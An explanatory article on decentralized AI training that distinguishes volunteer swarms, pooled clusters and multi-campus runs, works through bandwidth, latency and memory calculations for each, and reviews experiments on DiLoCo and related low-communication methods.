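# Volunteer swarms, pooled clusters and multi-campus runs in claims about decentralized AI training

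## Three arrangements that are all called decentralized training

Decentralized training means training a single AI model on hardware in several separate places, connected by long-distance links. Developers normally keep all the hardware in one datacenter. Large companies are interested in decentralized training because they struggle to find enough electricity at one site, while start-ups and open-source communities want to build large models without owning a datacenter.

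"Decentralized training" can mean people's home graphics cards joining a run for a few days, a dozen organisations each lending a powerful server, or one company spreading a training job over its own datacenters. These arrangements differ so much in hardware and connection speed that a result from one is weak evidence about the others until somebody checks what carries over.

### Why the chips must exchange data

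A language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the model goes through a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of text, the training program measures the error in the predictions and calculates in which direction a small change to each parameter would reduce it. This list of corrections is called the gradient. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly in those directions and moves on to the next batch. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners built in 2024, was trained this way on a trillion tokens, as Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024).

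Training a large model on one chip would take far too long, and the model would not fit in the chip's memory. Developers therefore split the work across many GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on a system for training over the internet, describes the usual ways of splitting it.

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The replicas average their gradients and all apply the same update, so they stay identical. Without this exchange, each replica would learn only from its own text and they would diverge, leaving many poorly trained models instead of one good one. The traffic is heavy because the gradient has one entry for each parameter. For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is about 40 gigabytes at 32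 bits per number, and ordinary data parallelism repeats the exchange at every step.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model across machines, with each holding a few consecutive layers. Each machine passes its intermediate results (activations) to the next, and gradients come back the other way. No machine needs room for the whole model, so the method appeals to people with small GPUs. However, data must cross the links between machines for every piece of text the model processes. Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications inside a layer, and developers usually keep it within a single server because it needs the fastest connections.

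Those connections get slower with distance. Avraham and colleagues put the links between GPUs in one server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and the links between servers in a datacenter at tens of gigabytes per second. Internet connections offer hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousandth of the datacenter network. The main response is low-communication training. In DiLoCo, the best-known method, each replica takes many steps alone before the replicas merge their changes. Developers often also compress what the replicas send. INTELLECT-1's servers worked for about 38 minutes between merges.

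### How to count training compute

Researchers compare runs by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations). There are two ways to get the number.

One way to estimate training compute is with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, which is roughly the number of operations needed. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradient takes about four more. For INTELLECT-1, the formula gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

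The other method multiplies the hardware's peak throughput in FLOP per second by the share of that peak that goes into useful work, and by the duration of the run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* applies it to a hypothetical ten-gigawatt run. A peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second, 30% of it useful, for about 100 days, gives some 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI called this a hundred times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time. On that estimate, Grok 4 took around 8,000 times the compute of INTELLECT-1.

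The middle term is easy to misread because "utilization" has two meanings. Jaghouar and colleagues report 83–96% compute utilization for INTELLECT-1 and also 36.2–41.4% model FLOPS utilization. The higher range reflects how little time the servers lost to synchronization. The lower one compares the useful arithmetic with the chips' theoretical maximum, and only this one belongs in the formula. Peak performance also depends on number format, since a chip performs more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI assumed 8-bit training when it rated a large Microsoft site, whereas Avraham and colleagues rated their contributors' GPUs at 16 bits.

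### Four questions that separate the arrangements

Most runs can be sorted by the size of each site, the number of independent owners, what links the sites, who admits the participants, and whether anybody pays them.

A *volunteer swarm* consists of many individually owned machines that are connected by ordinary internet links and can join or leave a run at any time. A typical participant brings one GPU. "Volunteer" refers to the freedom to come and go, so a swarm may still pay its members.

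With *pooled clusters*, a limited number of parties each contribute a multi-GPU server or a mid-sized cluster and train one model together using low-communication methods. The parties could be firms or states, and they may own or rent the hardware. Each party can usually hold a full replica of the model, so the slow links between parties only carry occasional merges.

In a *multi-campus run*, one developer trains one model across several of its own datacenters, usually connected by dedicated fibre. There are no outside participants to admit, and a site leaves the run only if the developer switches it off. Developers do this mostly because of electric power, since several sites of a few hundred megawatts can be easier to obtain than one site of several gigawatts.

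The table gives a real run for each.

| | Volunteer swarm | Pooled clusters | Multi-campus run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | Gemini 1.5 (Google) |
| Each site | One GPU, mostly consumer models | A server with eight H100s, Nvidia datacenter GPUs | A datacenter |
| Owners | 330 outside nodes over the run, about 60 at once, plus Pluralis | 30 compute sponsors, at most 14 servers at once | One |
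| Links | Internet, at least 200 Mbit/s | Internet, 500 Mbit/s to 4 Gbit/s | Distances not public |
| Admission | Open to any machine that meets the minimum requirements, while places last | Approved participants only | No outsiders |

The multi-campus column has the least evidence. Epoch AI describes Google's later Gemini 2.5 run as split among nearby datacenter buildings, which barely fits the definition. Large developers disclose much less about these runs than start-ups do about theirs, so much of what people believe about large developers' long-distance training is based on calculation.

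### How existing vocabularies divide the field

Epoch AI uses "decentralized training" for all three arrangements, which it covers in two articles. Its article on the power problem deals with company datacenters, with 23 sites on a 4,800 km private fibre network. Its article on training over the internet deals with what it says most people imagine, "thousands of small datacenters, or individual consumers" who pool spare compute. This split sensibly separates the largest companies from everyone else, but it groups pooled clusters with volunteer swarms, and the second article uses evidence from both. Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty with a typical consumer upload speed of about 60 Mbit/s, and cites INTELLECT-1 to show that developers can get around it. INTELLECT-1's servers had links between 8 and 67 times as fast, and eight datacenter GPUs each. Both facts are correct, but a reader could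 conclude that people with home connections had already done what INTELLECT-1 did.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, draw the line differently. They write about governance, where it matters a great deal whether a regulator could contact someone in charge. They define distributed training as training across physically distant pools of compute under a central coordinator, and decentralised training as training on a community's compute without one. Their chart sorts runs by the number of contributing parties and the number of locations. Grok 3 had one party in one location. GPT-4.5 had one party in many locations and counts as distributed, while INTELLECT-1 had many parties in many locations and counts as decentralised. The chart shows only a question mark for runs in which many parties put their compute in one location.

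The chart puts INTELLECT-1 under *decentralised* because thirty parties supplied the hardware, but the run seems to fit the definition of *distributed* training, which is distant pools of compute with a central coordinator. Prime Intellect restricted the run to approved participants, and a master store tracked which servers were present by the signals they sent, so a server that crashed dropped out. Kryś and colleagues note that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised and that developers hold this up as a goal. Pooled clusters have no clear place whether the definition of decentralised training is applied strictly or loosely. A strict reading leaves the category empty at the time they wrote, and a loose one groups sponsors with datacenter servers together with owners of single gaming cards.

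The companies' own labels do not help much either. Pluralis let any qualifying machine join Pluralis-8B, so the run was about as close to a swarm as any of its size. But Avraham and colleagues write that it "was not decentralized", because it needed particular machines that Pluralis operated. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) call their run decentralized, though its participants each needed far more expensive equipment than Pluralis-8B's did.

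### Hybrids, and two ways to go wrong

The four questions have independent answers, and real runs combine them freely. Covenant-72B is the clearest example. It resembled an open swarm in admission and payment, since anyone could take part without approval and a blockchain-based system rewarded participants whose contributions improved the model. In hardware and scale it was closer to a set of small clusters. The organisers expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 datacenter GPUs, and no more than 20 participants contributed to any one merge.

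Swarms can also include datacenter machines. Pluralis runs combine home GPUs, instances from major cloud providers and GPUs from small marketplace operators, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*. A member may be a business that rents its machine from a cloud provider. A node can still be a single GPU, but a cloud machine does not have a household's upload speed, and whoever runs it probably has different reasons for joining.

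Kryś and colleagues describe a case that fits none of the three arrangements neatly. Some regulations apply only to models above a threshold of training compute. A developer who wanted to avoid them could split one run among several cloud providers and synchronize the parts rarely. The run would have one party at many locations, which puts it in the same category as GPT-4.5. But the developer would rent the clusters and could connect them over the ordinary internet, so the engineering would resemble INTELLECT-1's.

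Which answers matter most depends on the claim. Site size and link speed largely determine how big a model a run can hold, how often its machines can synchronize, and how much time they waste. Ownership, admission and payment affect how much hardware a run can attract, who can stop it, and how much it must guard against bad participants. Covenant-72B is therefore evidence about pooled clusters if the question is whether a 72-billion-parameter model can be trained over the internet. It is also evidence that open admission can work among participants who have eight B200s.

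Confusing these arrangements can lead to two opposite errors. Optimists may credit volunteers with what better-equipped participants achieved, for example by assuming that a "permissionless 72-billion-parameter run" used home computers. Skeptics may judge pooled clusters by the limits of home machines. A calculation based on a household upload speed or the memory of a gaming card may be sound and still have little to do with thirty firms that each own a server.

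The word "node" makes both errors easier to make. In Pluralis-8B a node was a machine with one GPU, and in INTELLECT-1 it was a server with eight. Lidin and colleagues use the word "peer" for a participant with eight or more GPUs. Covenant-72B took around fifteen times as much compute as Pluralis-8B, but someone comparing the 20 peers in a Covenant-72B merge with Pluralis-8B's 330 contributor nodes would guess that Pluralis had the larger run. Avraham and colleagues measured about 3 × 10²² FLOP for Pluralis-8B. For Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, the formula above gives nearly 5 × 10²³.

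## What bandwidth and memory calculations say about each arrangement

People who call decentralized training impossible usually rely on a short calculation about link speed. The arithmetic is correct, but the result ranges from thousands of years to a few days, depending on which arrangement's link speed is used.

### The time for one synchronization

When data-parallel replicas exchange their gradients without compression, each synchronization takes

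time = 2 × parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth

The factor of 2 is there because each replica sends its own gradient and receives the merged one. The formula does not include the number of replicas, so adding participants does not shorten the exchange.

Epoch AI applies the formula to a model like DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per parameter and a home upload speed of 60 Mbps, one update takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8 days. DeepSeek v3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 8 days each, they would take about 5,000 years.

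The same model gives very different results on the links that the other arrangements use.

| Link | Typical of | One update | 235,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 Mbps home uplink | Volunteer swarm | 8 days | About 5,000 years |
| 1 Gbps server connection | Pooled clusters | 12 hours | About 320 years |
| 10 Tbps dedicated fibre | Multi-campus run | 4 seconds | 12 days |

A run of 100 days with 235,000 updates has about 37 seconds for each, so four seconds of synchronization is tolerable, and sending 16-bit numbers would halve it. The existing MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries 200 Tbps, twenty times the 10 Tbps assumed here, and Epoch AI's ten-gigawatt design assumes 6,000 Tbps between neighbouring sites. Kryś and colleagues point to analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could use "dark fibre", which is unused cable already in the ground.

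The middle row shows that pooled clusters would also fail if they synchronized this way. Even for INTELLECT-1, a far smaller model, a full exchange over 1 Gbps would have taken nearly 11 minutes after every step, while its servers needed only about 23 seconds to compute the step. Larger batches would reduce the number of updates, but beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, extra text adds little to the accuracy of the gradient.

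The impossibility result applies to training over ordinary internet links with a full, uncompressed exchange after every batch. Low-communication training drops the second condition. Covenant-72B's replicas took 30 steps between merges and compressed their updates more than 146-fold, so each uploaded roughly 1/4,400 as much per step as in the formula. Lidin and colleagues report about 70 seconds of communication in each 20-minute round. For the DeepSeek-sized model, the same savings would cut the home machine's upload time to about 80 seconds per step, or seven months over the run. Downloads would add to that, since each replica has to fetch every other replica's update.

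The formula's limit on model size also depends on how long a developer is willing to wait for each synchronization. Epoch AI calculates that a 60 Mbps uplink can serve a model of about 600 million parameters if each synchronization may take ten minutes. In Epoch AI's article on company datacenters, the limit for a 10 Gbps office line is almost the same, 560 million, even though the line is more than 160 times as fast, mainly because synchronization is limited to one second there.

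### Delay over long distances

Bandwidth is how much data a link carries per second. Latency is the delay before data arrives, and more bandwidth does not remove it. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher at the time, says training a frontier model across a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible. He cites both bandwidth and latency, and notes that light in fibre travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

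How much distance matters depends on how the developer splits the model. Tensor parallelism, which divides the work inside each layer, needs an exchange after every one or two matrix multiplications. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* counts four exchanges per layer for each update, or 480 for a model with 120 layers. Inside a datacenter, where each exchange has a delay of 9 microseconds, they add about 4 milliseconds to every update. In Epoch AI's multi-campus design, a signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fibre, so the same exchanges would add more than 11 seconds.

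Data parallelism incurs the 24-millisecond delay only once per update, which is why a developer would use it between campuses. Erdil's conclusion is about ordinary computers on the internet, and the speed of light alone is not enough reason to apply it to campuses connected by private fibre.

### Who can hold a replica

Low-communication methods reduce how much data each replica sends, but each replica still has to store the whole model, so the participant with the least GPU memory limits the model's size. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) reports that most earlier attempts to train neural networks with volunteers had this limit.

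Training takes much more memory than storing the parameters alone. For each parameter, the program stores the parameter itself, its gradient, and two running averages used by AdamW, a common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the model). At 32 bits each, these four numbers take 16 bytes, so a model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1,150 GB.

A gaming card with 24 GB would hold about a fiftieth of a full replica. The parameters alone, rounded to 16 bits, take 144 GB. A card that had to hold a full replica could train a model of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and that leaves no room for the activations the GPU also stores during training.

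A server with eight B200s has about 1,440 GB of GPU memory, so the state fits, though not by much. Covenant-72B's compression method also stores one number per parameter to track the part of each update that the replica did not send. At 32 bits, this adds 288 GB and fills the server. To make room, Lidin and colleagues' program moves that record out of GPU memory while the GPUs train, then swaps it with AdamW's averages when the replicas merge. An older server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which was plenty for INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters but would not hold the state for 72 billion at 32 bits. The size of model that fits in memory therefore differs among pooled clusters, as well as between them and home machines.

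Owners of small GPUs can stretch this limit by keeping part of the training state in the computer's ordinary memory and loading it onto the GPU when needed. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, tested this on four layers as wide as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Offloading took 273 minutes to process a large batch and needed 190 GB of ordinary memory, while spreading the layers over several GPUs took 168 minutes. With narrower layers, offloading was faster. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* notes that some laptops, such as those with Apple's M3 Max and 128 GB, share one large memory between processor and graphics. At 16 bytes per parameter, 128 GB holds 8 billion parameters, which is more than a small GPU can hold but only a ninth of the number in Covenant-72B.

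### What it costs to split the layers

For larger models, home machines need pipeline parallelism, where each machine holds only a few layers. Pluralis argues that small GPUs are enough because the parameters of one Llama 3 70B layer take only about 2 GB at 16 bits. With gradients and optimizer state at 32 bits, a layer needs seven or eight times as much memory, which still fits on a 24 GB card. Covenant-72B has 80 layers of roughly 14 GB each, so about 80 gaming cards in a chain could hold one replica.

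For every token, a card in the middle of this chain sends one list of activations and one of gradients. For Covenant-72B, each list has 8,192 numbers, the model's width. At 16 bits per number, the card uploads about 260,000 bits, which takes 4.4 milliseconds at 60 Mbps. If the card delivers 24 trillion operations per second, around 30% of the peak of a top gaming card, the computing takes about 0.23 milliseconds. The card would spend roughly twenty times as long sending data as computing. Merging replicas less often would not reduce this traffic.

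Ryabinin and colleagues found that the ratio of computation to communication rises as models grow, and named this the square-cube law. They start from a simplified pipeline in which each layer and the data passing through it are both n × n matrices. Multiplying the two takes on the order of n³ operations, but only the n² numbers in the result have to cross the network, so a larger n gives each machine more work per number sent. In a real language model with a fixed batch, doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation and doubles the traffic.

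Wider models kept GPUs busier in tests on V100s, an older Nvidia datacenter GPU, over a 500 Mb/s link. With a small model like BERT-base, 768 numbers wide, the GPUs were busy 18% of the time. This rose to 32% at a width of 4,096 and to 82% at GPT-3's width of 12,288. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, about what one would expect between continents, lowered the GPT-3 figure from 82% to 60%.

Under the law, slow links matter less for big models, but a faster GPU cancels some of the benefit because it finishes its layers sooner and then waits for the same amount of data. Wider layers also need more memory. If Covenant-72B were twice as wide, the card in the example above would spend ten times as long sending as computing, instead of twenty. But each layer would have four times as many parameters and need about 58 GB, more than the card has.

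Making a model deeper avoids the memory problem, and Pluralis suggests reaching a trillion parameters this way. But extra layers do not improve the ratio for a card that holds one layer, and they lengthen the chain. Ryabinin and colleagues estimate that splitting individual layers between machines at 500 Mb/s would only be practical for layers more than 65,000 units wide, eight times Covenant-72B's width.

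The paper's own large run trained over connections of less than 200 Mb/s, but it relied on an unusual design. It used 400 cloud machines, each with one T4, a low-power datacenter GPU. Sixteen consecutive layers shared the same parameters, so each machine did a lot of computing for each transfer, and the activations used only 8 bits per number. In a speed test, this setup reached about 90% of the throughput possible with a perfect network, compared with 46% for ordinary layers. Even with shared layers, keeping a T4 fully busy took about 320 Mb/s of upload, five times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home.

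Stronger compression could close the gap. In *Subspace Networks*, a paper from Pluralis, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) claim to compress the traffic between layers up to 100-fold and to train over links as slow as 80 Mbps. Compression of 100-fold would reduce the 4.4 milliseconds in the example to 0.04, well below the computing time.

### Model quality and the supply of machines

These calculations don't show whether the compressed run still produces a good model. Compression is riskier in a pipeline than between replicas. Replicas compress their updates separately, so the errors can partly average out, while each pipeline stage works on the distorted output of the stage before it, so errors build up. Ramasinghe and colleagues report no loss of quality from their method, but *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky,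 2026) compared it with uncompressed training on the same number of tokens and found a substantial loss of accuracy. The paper's own variant, in which each stage learns how to compress its output, came within 1% of the uncompressed model on standard tests. The models tested had at most 1 billion parameters, though, so the result is weak evidence about a model with 72 billion.

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 70-billion-parameter model in four stages, with the traffic compressed to an eighth. The machines stayed busy more than 97% of the time on links of 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s. But when the team trained a 512-million-parameter model with the same compression, its loss, the measure of prediction error, was 3.8% higher than without compression. At 768-fold compression it was 12.4% higher. Mixing compressed and uncompressed replicas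 narrowed the gap, as did training on 20% more text. Two of the researchers also worked on the Janson paper, so the two papers' results are not fully independent.

The simulation's 97% figure describes small members of a pooled cluster and is easy to misapply to a volunteer swarm. A quarter of a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 280 GB of training state, so each of the four participants would need a server with several datacenter GPUs. Data would have to cross many more links in a chain of gaming cards.

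The formulas also assume that every machine stays connected. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred active volunteers, at least one had network trouble in most training steps. They handled this by averaging in small groups, so that a failure affected only its own group.

Training also requires enough machines. Delivering Covenant-72B's training compute in 100 days would take 5.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 2,300 gaming cards like the one above running without a break. Pluralis-8B had about 60 outside machines at a time. Better compression does not reduce the number of cards needed, and link speeds don't show how many owners would leave their cards running for three months.

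## Experiments on training with rare communication

Letting replicas train separately for many steps reduces network traffic but changes the training, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how good the merged model is. Much of the evidence comes from Google teams using their own datacenter chips. Pluralis has tested conditions closer to a volunteer swarm, on models of about 1 billion parameters.

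### How DiLoCo works

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapts an idea from federated learning, a family of methods for training on data that stays on many separate devices.

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica trains alone on its own share of the data for H steps, using AdamW. Replica i finishes with its own parameters, θᵢ.
3. Each replica sends the difference between its starting point and its finishing point, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
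4. The program averages the differences from all k replicas: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. A second optimizer, known as the outer optimizer, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ.
6. Every replica replaces its own parameters with the new θ, and the next round begins.

If the outer optimizer simply subtracted Δ from θ, the new model would be the plain average of the replicas. Douillard and colleagues found that this performed poorly. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of the movement from earlier rounds into the current one, so steps grow larger in directions the replicas share round after round.

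The replicas communicate only in steps 3 to 6. With H = 500, they communicate 1/500 as often as in ordinary data parallelism.

### The first results

The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters. The team trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps, then continued with eight replicas for another 64,000 steps on a large collection of web text, merging them 128 times. The table compares the result with three alternatives by perplexity, which is calculated from the loss. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

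| Method | Compute | Duration | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism with 8× the batch | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo with eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica taking 8× the steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat ordinary data parallelism on the same compute, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The data-parallel run processed about 4 million tokens per step, a very large batch for such a small model. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, later found that oversized batches hurt ordinary training much more than DiLoCo. When they tuned the batch size and learning rate separately for each method, DiLoCo with eight replicas did worse than data parallelism at every model size they tuned.

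Douillard and colleagues found that merging replicas every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. They also gave each replica a different kind of text, which might have made the replicas diverge more, but quality was about the same as with randomly shuffled text. This matters for pooled clusters whose members bring their own data.

Adding replicas helped much less. Every replica in this test did a fixed amount of work, so 64 replicas used eight times the compute of eight. Perplexity barely improved, from 15.02 with eight replicas to 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. The model had not reached its limit, because the single replica that took eight times the steps got to 14.72 with an eighth of the compute that the 64 replicas used.

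Google DeepMind ran all of this itself. Its researchers describe each worker as having an "island" of devices with fast connections inside and poor connections to the other islands. Pooled clusters have similar hardware, but with separate owners. The model, however, was small enough for home machines. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes 2.4 GB, and a full uncompressed exchange, needed once every 500 steps, would take 160 seconds at 60 Mbps. Both figures would be far higher for a model hundreds of times larger, so the experiment is not evidence that gaming cards could hold replicas of one.

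### Making the messages smaller and smoother

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but concentrates it in bursts. The replicas send nothing for hundreds of steps, then all send an update the size of the whole model and wait. According to Epoch AI, the servers in INTELLECT-1 spent seven minutes synchronizing after each round.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, split the model into fragments and merged them at different steps. With 24 fragments, each merged every 24 steps, a replica of a 10-billion-parameter model sends about 400 million parameters at each step instead of all 10 billion at every 24th. The replicas keep computing while a fragment is being sent, and apply the merged version a few steps late. Small delays barely affect quality. With two replicas and a delay of ten steps or more, the team got better results by averaging the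 merged fragment with the replica's own version, which preserves some of the progress made in the meantime.

The method also sends its updates as 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI says the combined techniques reduce bandwidth use 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism. It also estimates that if INTELLECT-1 had kept computing while it communicated, instead of pausing for seven minutes at a time, the same links could have supported a model at least twice as large. The replicas still have to synchronize together, so one slow or broken replica delays the others.

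SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further in cutting the size of each message. All four of its authors later worked on Covenant-72B, which uses it. The method combines DiLoCo's long gaps with three operations on the update:

- *Top-k selection.* Each replica sends only the largest entries and leaves out the rest.
- *Quantization.* It rounds the entries it does send to a few bits each.
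- *Error feedback.* It stores whatever it left out or rounded away and adds this to its next update.

Error feedback prevents small but steady changes from being lost. Suppose one entry changes by 0.3 in every round and a replica sends only entries above 1. The replica adds each unsent change to a stored remainder, so the total reaches 1.2 in the fourth round and the replica sends it. Without the stored remainder, that parameter would never move.

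Top-k selection saves less bandwidth than the fraction of values sent suggests, because the receiver also needs a list of which values were sent. Switching INTELLECT-1's 8-bit numbers to 4 bits and sending only a quarter of them, as in SparseLoCo, reduces the values to an average of 1 bit per parameter. A list marking each parameter as sent or not sent adds another bit. The total is 2 bits instead of 8, a fourfold saving, and even an ideal encoding of the list would only raise that to about 4.4. Epoch AI's calculation that these changes would make room for a model eight times as large counts only the values. Methods that pick entries at random don't need to send the list, because every replica can generate the same one for itself.

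Another Google team, working on a later version of DiLoCo, found that quality held up when it rounded updates from 16 bits to 4 but fell unacceptably at 2 bits and 1 bit. Covenant-72B's 146-fold compression is far more aggressive, so error feedback is an important part of its method.

### What each additional replica costs

In the 2023 experiment, each added replica trained on additional data. Measuring the effect of splitting a run requires dividing a fixed amount of data among more replicas. Charles and colleagues did this for models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight replicas and a merge every 30 steps. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter and tuned each one separately. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters with up to four replicas, using settings predicted from the smaller models.

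The table shows how much higher the loss was than with ordinary data parallelism. The last column converts the eight-replica penalty into compute. In the team's fits, loss scales with the number of parameters to the power −0.095. Compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models are also trained for longer here, so offsetting a 1% higher loss takes about 23% more compute.

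| Model size | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas | Extra compute to offset 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% | 1.9× |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% | 1.4× |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.3× |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested | |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues emphasize that DiLoCo can beat ordinary training at larger sizes, which is true with one or two replicas. With four, the penalty stays near 0.3% above 2.4 billion parameters. The team didn't tune the two largest models individually, so better settings might reduce it. But these results don't support the assumption that the penalty vanishes for large models with many replicas.

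A run with a single DiLoCo replica is a useful control because it has no other replicas to communicate with. It beat ordinary training at every size, by 0.1% to 0.4%, so some of DiLoCo's good results come from the outer momentum rather than from distribution. Compared with that stronger baseline, eight replicas need about 1.35 times the compute at 2.4 billion parameters, a little more than the table shows.

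Epoch AI reads the study as showing that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. It doesn't show its steps, but the figure is reasonable. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their model sizes and replica counts, in which loss grows as the number of replicas to the power 0.0116. For eight replicas, that is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 1.6.

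Epoch AI then extends the result to larger numbers by assuming that every eightfold increase in replicas costs another factor of 1.5. For n replicas, the penalty is

compute penalty = 1.5^(log₈ n)

which gives about 1.6 for 10 replicas, 1.8 for 20 and 6 for 10,000. The first two numbers cover the range of pooled clusters so far and sit just outside the data. At that scale the formula is a decent rough guide, and for a model with tens of billions of parameters it may even be too pessimistic, since the penalty was smaller in larger models.

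The third number is an extrapolation, which Epoch AI itself calls naive. Going from one replica to 10,000 takes more than four eightfold increases, and the experiments cover only the first. Small differences in the penalty for eight replicas also compound. If that penalty is 1.35 instead of 1.5, the formula gives about 4 for 10,000 replicas, and if it is 1.6, about 8.

Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows more slowly than the number of replicas. In their fit, it about doubles from one replica to eight, so each of the eight processes roughly a quarter as many tokens per step as a single replica would. If the same fit held at 10,000 replicas, each would process less than a four-hundredth as many. Each replica would finish a step quickly but still have to send an update of the same size, so the replicas would have to take far more steps between merges or spend most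 of their time sending updates.

The formula counts replicas, not machines. If 10,000 home machines each held a full model, they would be 10,000 replicas, and the formula would give a penalty of 6. With a model like Covenant-72B, about 80 gaming cards would share each replica, so 10,000 cards would form 125 replicas and the penalty would be 2.6. This is still far outside the data, and the estimate leaves out the losses from compressing traffic between layers. A calculation for a volunteer swarm would have to add those losses, while pooled clusters with a full replica at each site would avoid them.

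Charles and colleagues had datacenters in mind. They trained on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and estimated training times for three hypothetical networks between sites. The slowest ran at 10 Gbps, two and a half times the speed of the fastest connection in INTELLECT-1. Few members of a volunteer swarm would have what this paper calls "low bandwidth".

In a simulation of a 671-billion-parameter model like DeepSeek v3, ordinary data parallelism needs 324 Gbps to keep the chips computing half the time. Merging every 300 steps reduces this to 1.7 Gbps, within reach of a well-connected server. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time takes 28 Gbps even with the rare merges. One developer with private fibre could easily provide that, but pooled clusters on ordinary connections would also need compression.

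### Training that does not wait for slow or broken machines

DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo both stall when one replica fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) presents a version that avoids this problem. Its replicas, called learners, train continuously without waiting for each other. They exchange fragments of the model with a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors and performs the outer step.

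When a fragment is due for merging, the syncer waits only for a minimum number of learners, the quorum, which the team usually set to one. It then allows a short grace period for others. Learners that processed more tokens since the last merge get more weight in the merge, and a learner that was offline rejoins by copying the current parameters.

The team tested this mainly with eight learners, training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It simulated the failures of a far larger system by assuming that each chip breaks down once a year on average, so that with 1.2 million chips, one fails about every 26 seconds. At that scale, ordinary training used only 58% of its capacity for useful work, even when it could drop the broken section and carry on, because the whole system paused each time to reorganize. Decoupled DiLoCo achieved 88%. With a more realistic 150,000 chips, ordinary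 training achieved 88% and Decoupled DiLoCo 98%.

These percentages come from a model of failures applied to a run on roughly 1,000 real chips, while the quality measurements come from real training. Average scores on text benchmarks were 69.8 for Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7 for ordinary training under the heaviest failures. The two methods also scored about the same on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

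The Decoupled DiLoCo results do not show that training with eight replicas is now as efficient as ordinary training. Charles and colleagues measured loss, which picks up small differences, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo relied on benchmark scores, which are noisy. After further training, its models scored 35.4 and 28.7 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 23.8 for the ordinary model, but about 3 points lower than the ordinary model on a knowledge test. Swings of that size could easily hide a 1% difference in loss, which is equivalent to over a fifth of the compute.

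The paper identifies one reason why extra replicas cause trouble. The updates from different learners point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. The average of M such updates is shorter than each one by a factor of about √M, or almost three for eight learners. Consistent with this, Charles and colleagues found that the best outer learning rate, the multiplier on the merged update, rises with the number of replicas. Decoupled DiLoCo restores the lost length by averaging the length and direction of the updates separately. For most of the model, this helped little with eight learners but greatly with sixteen.

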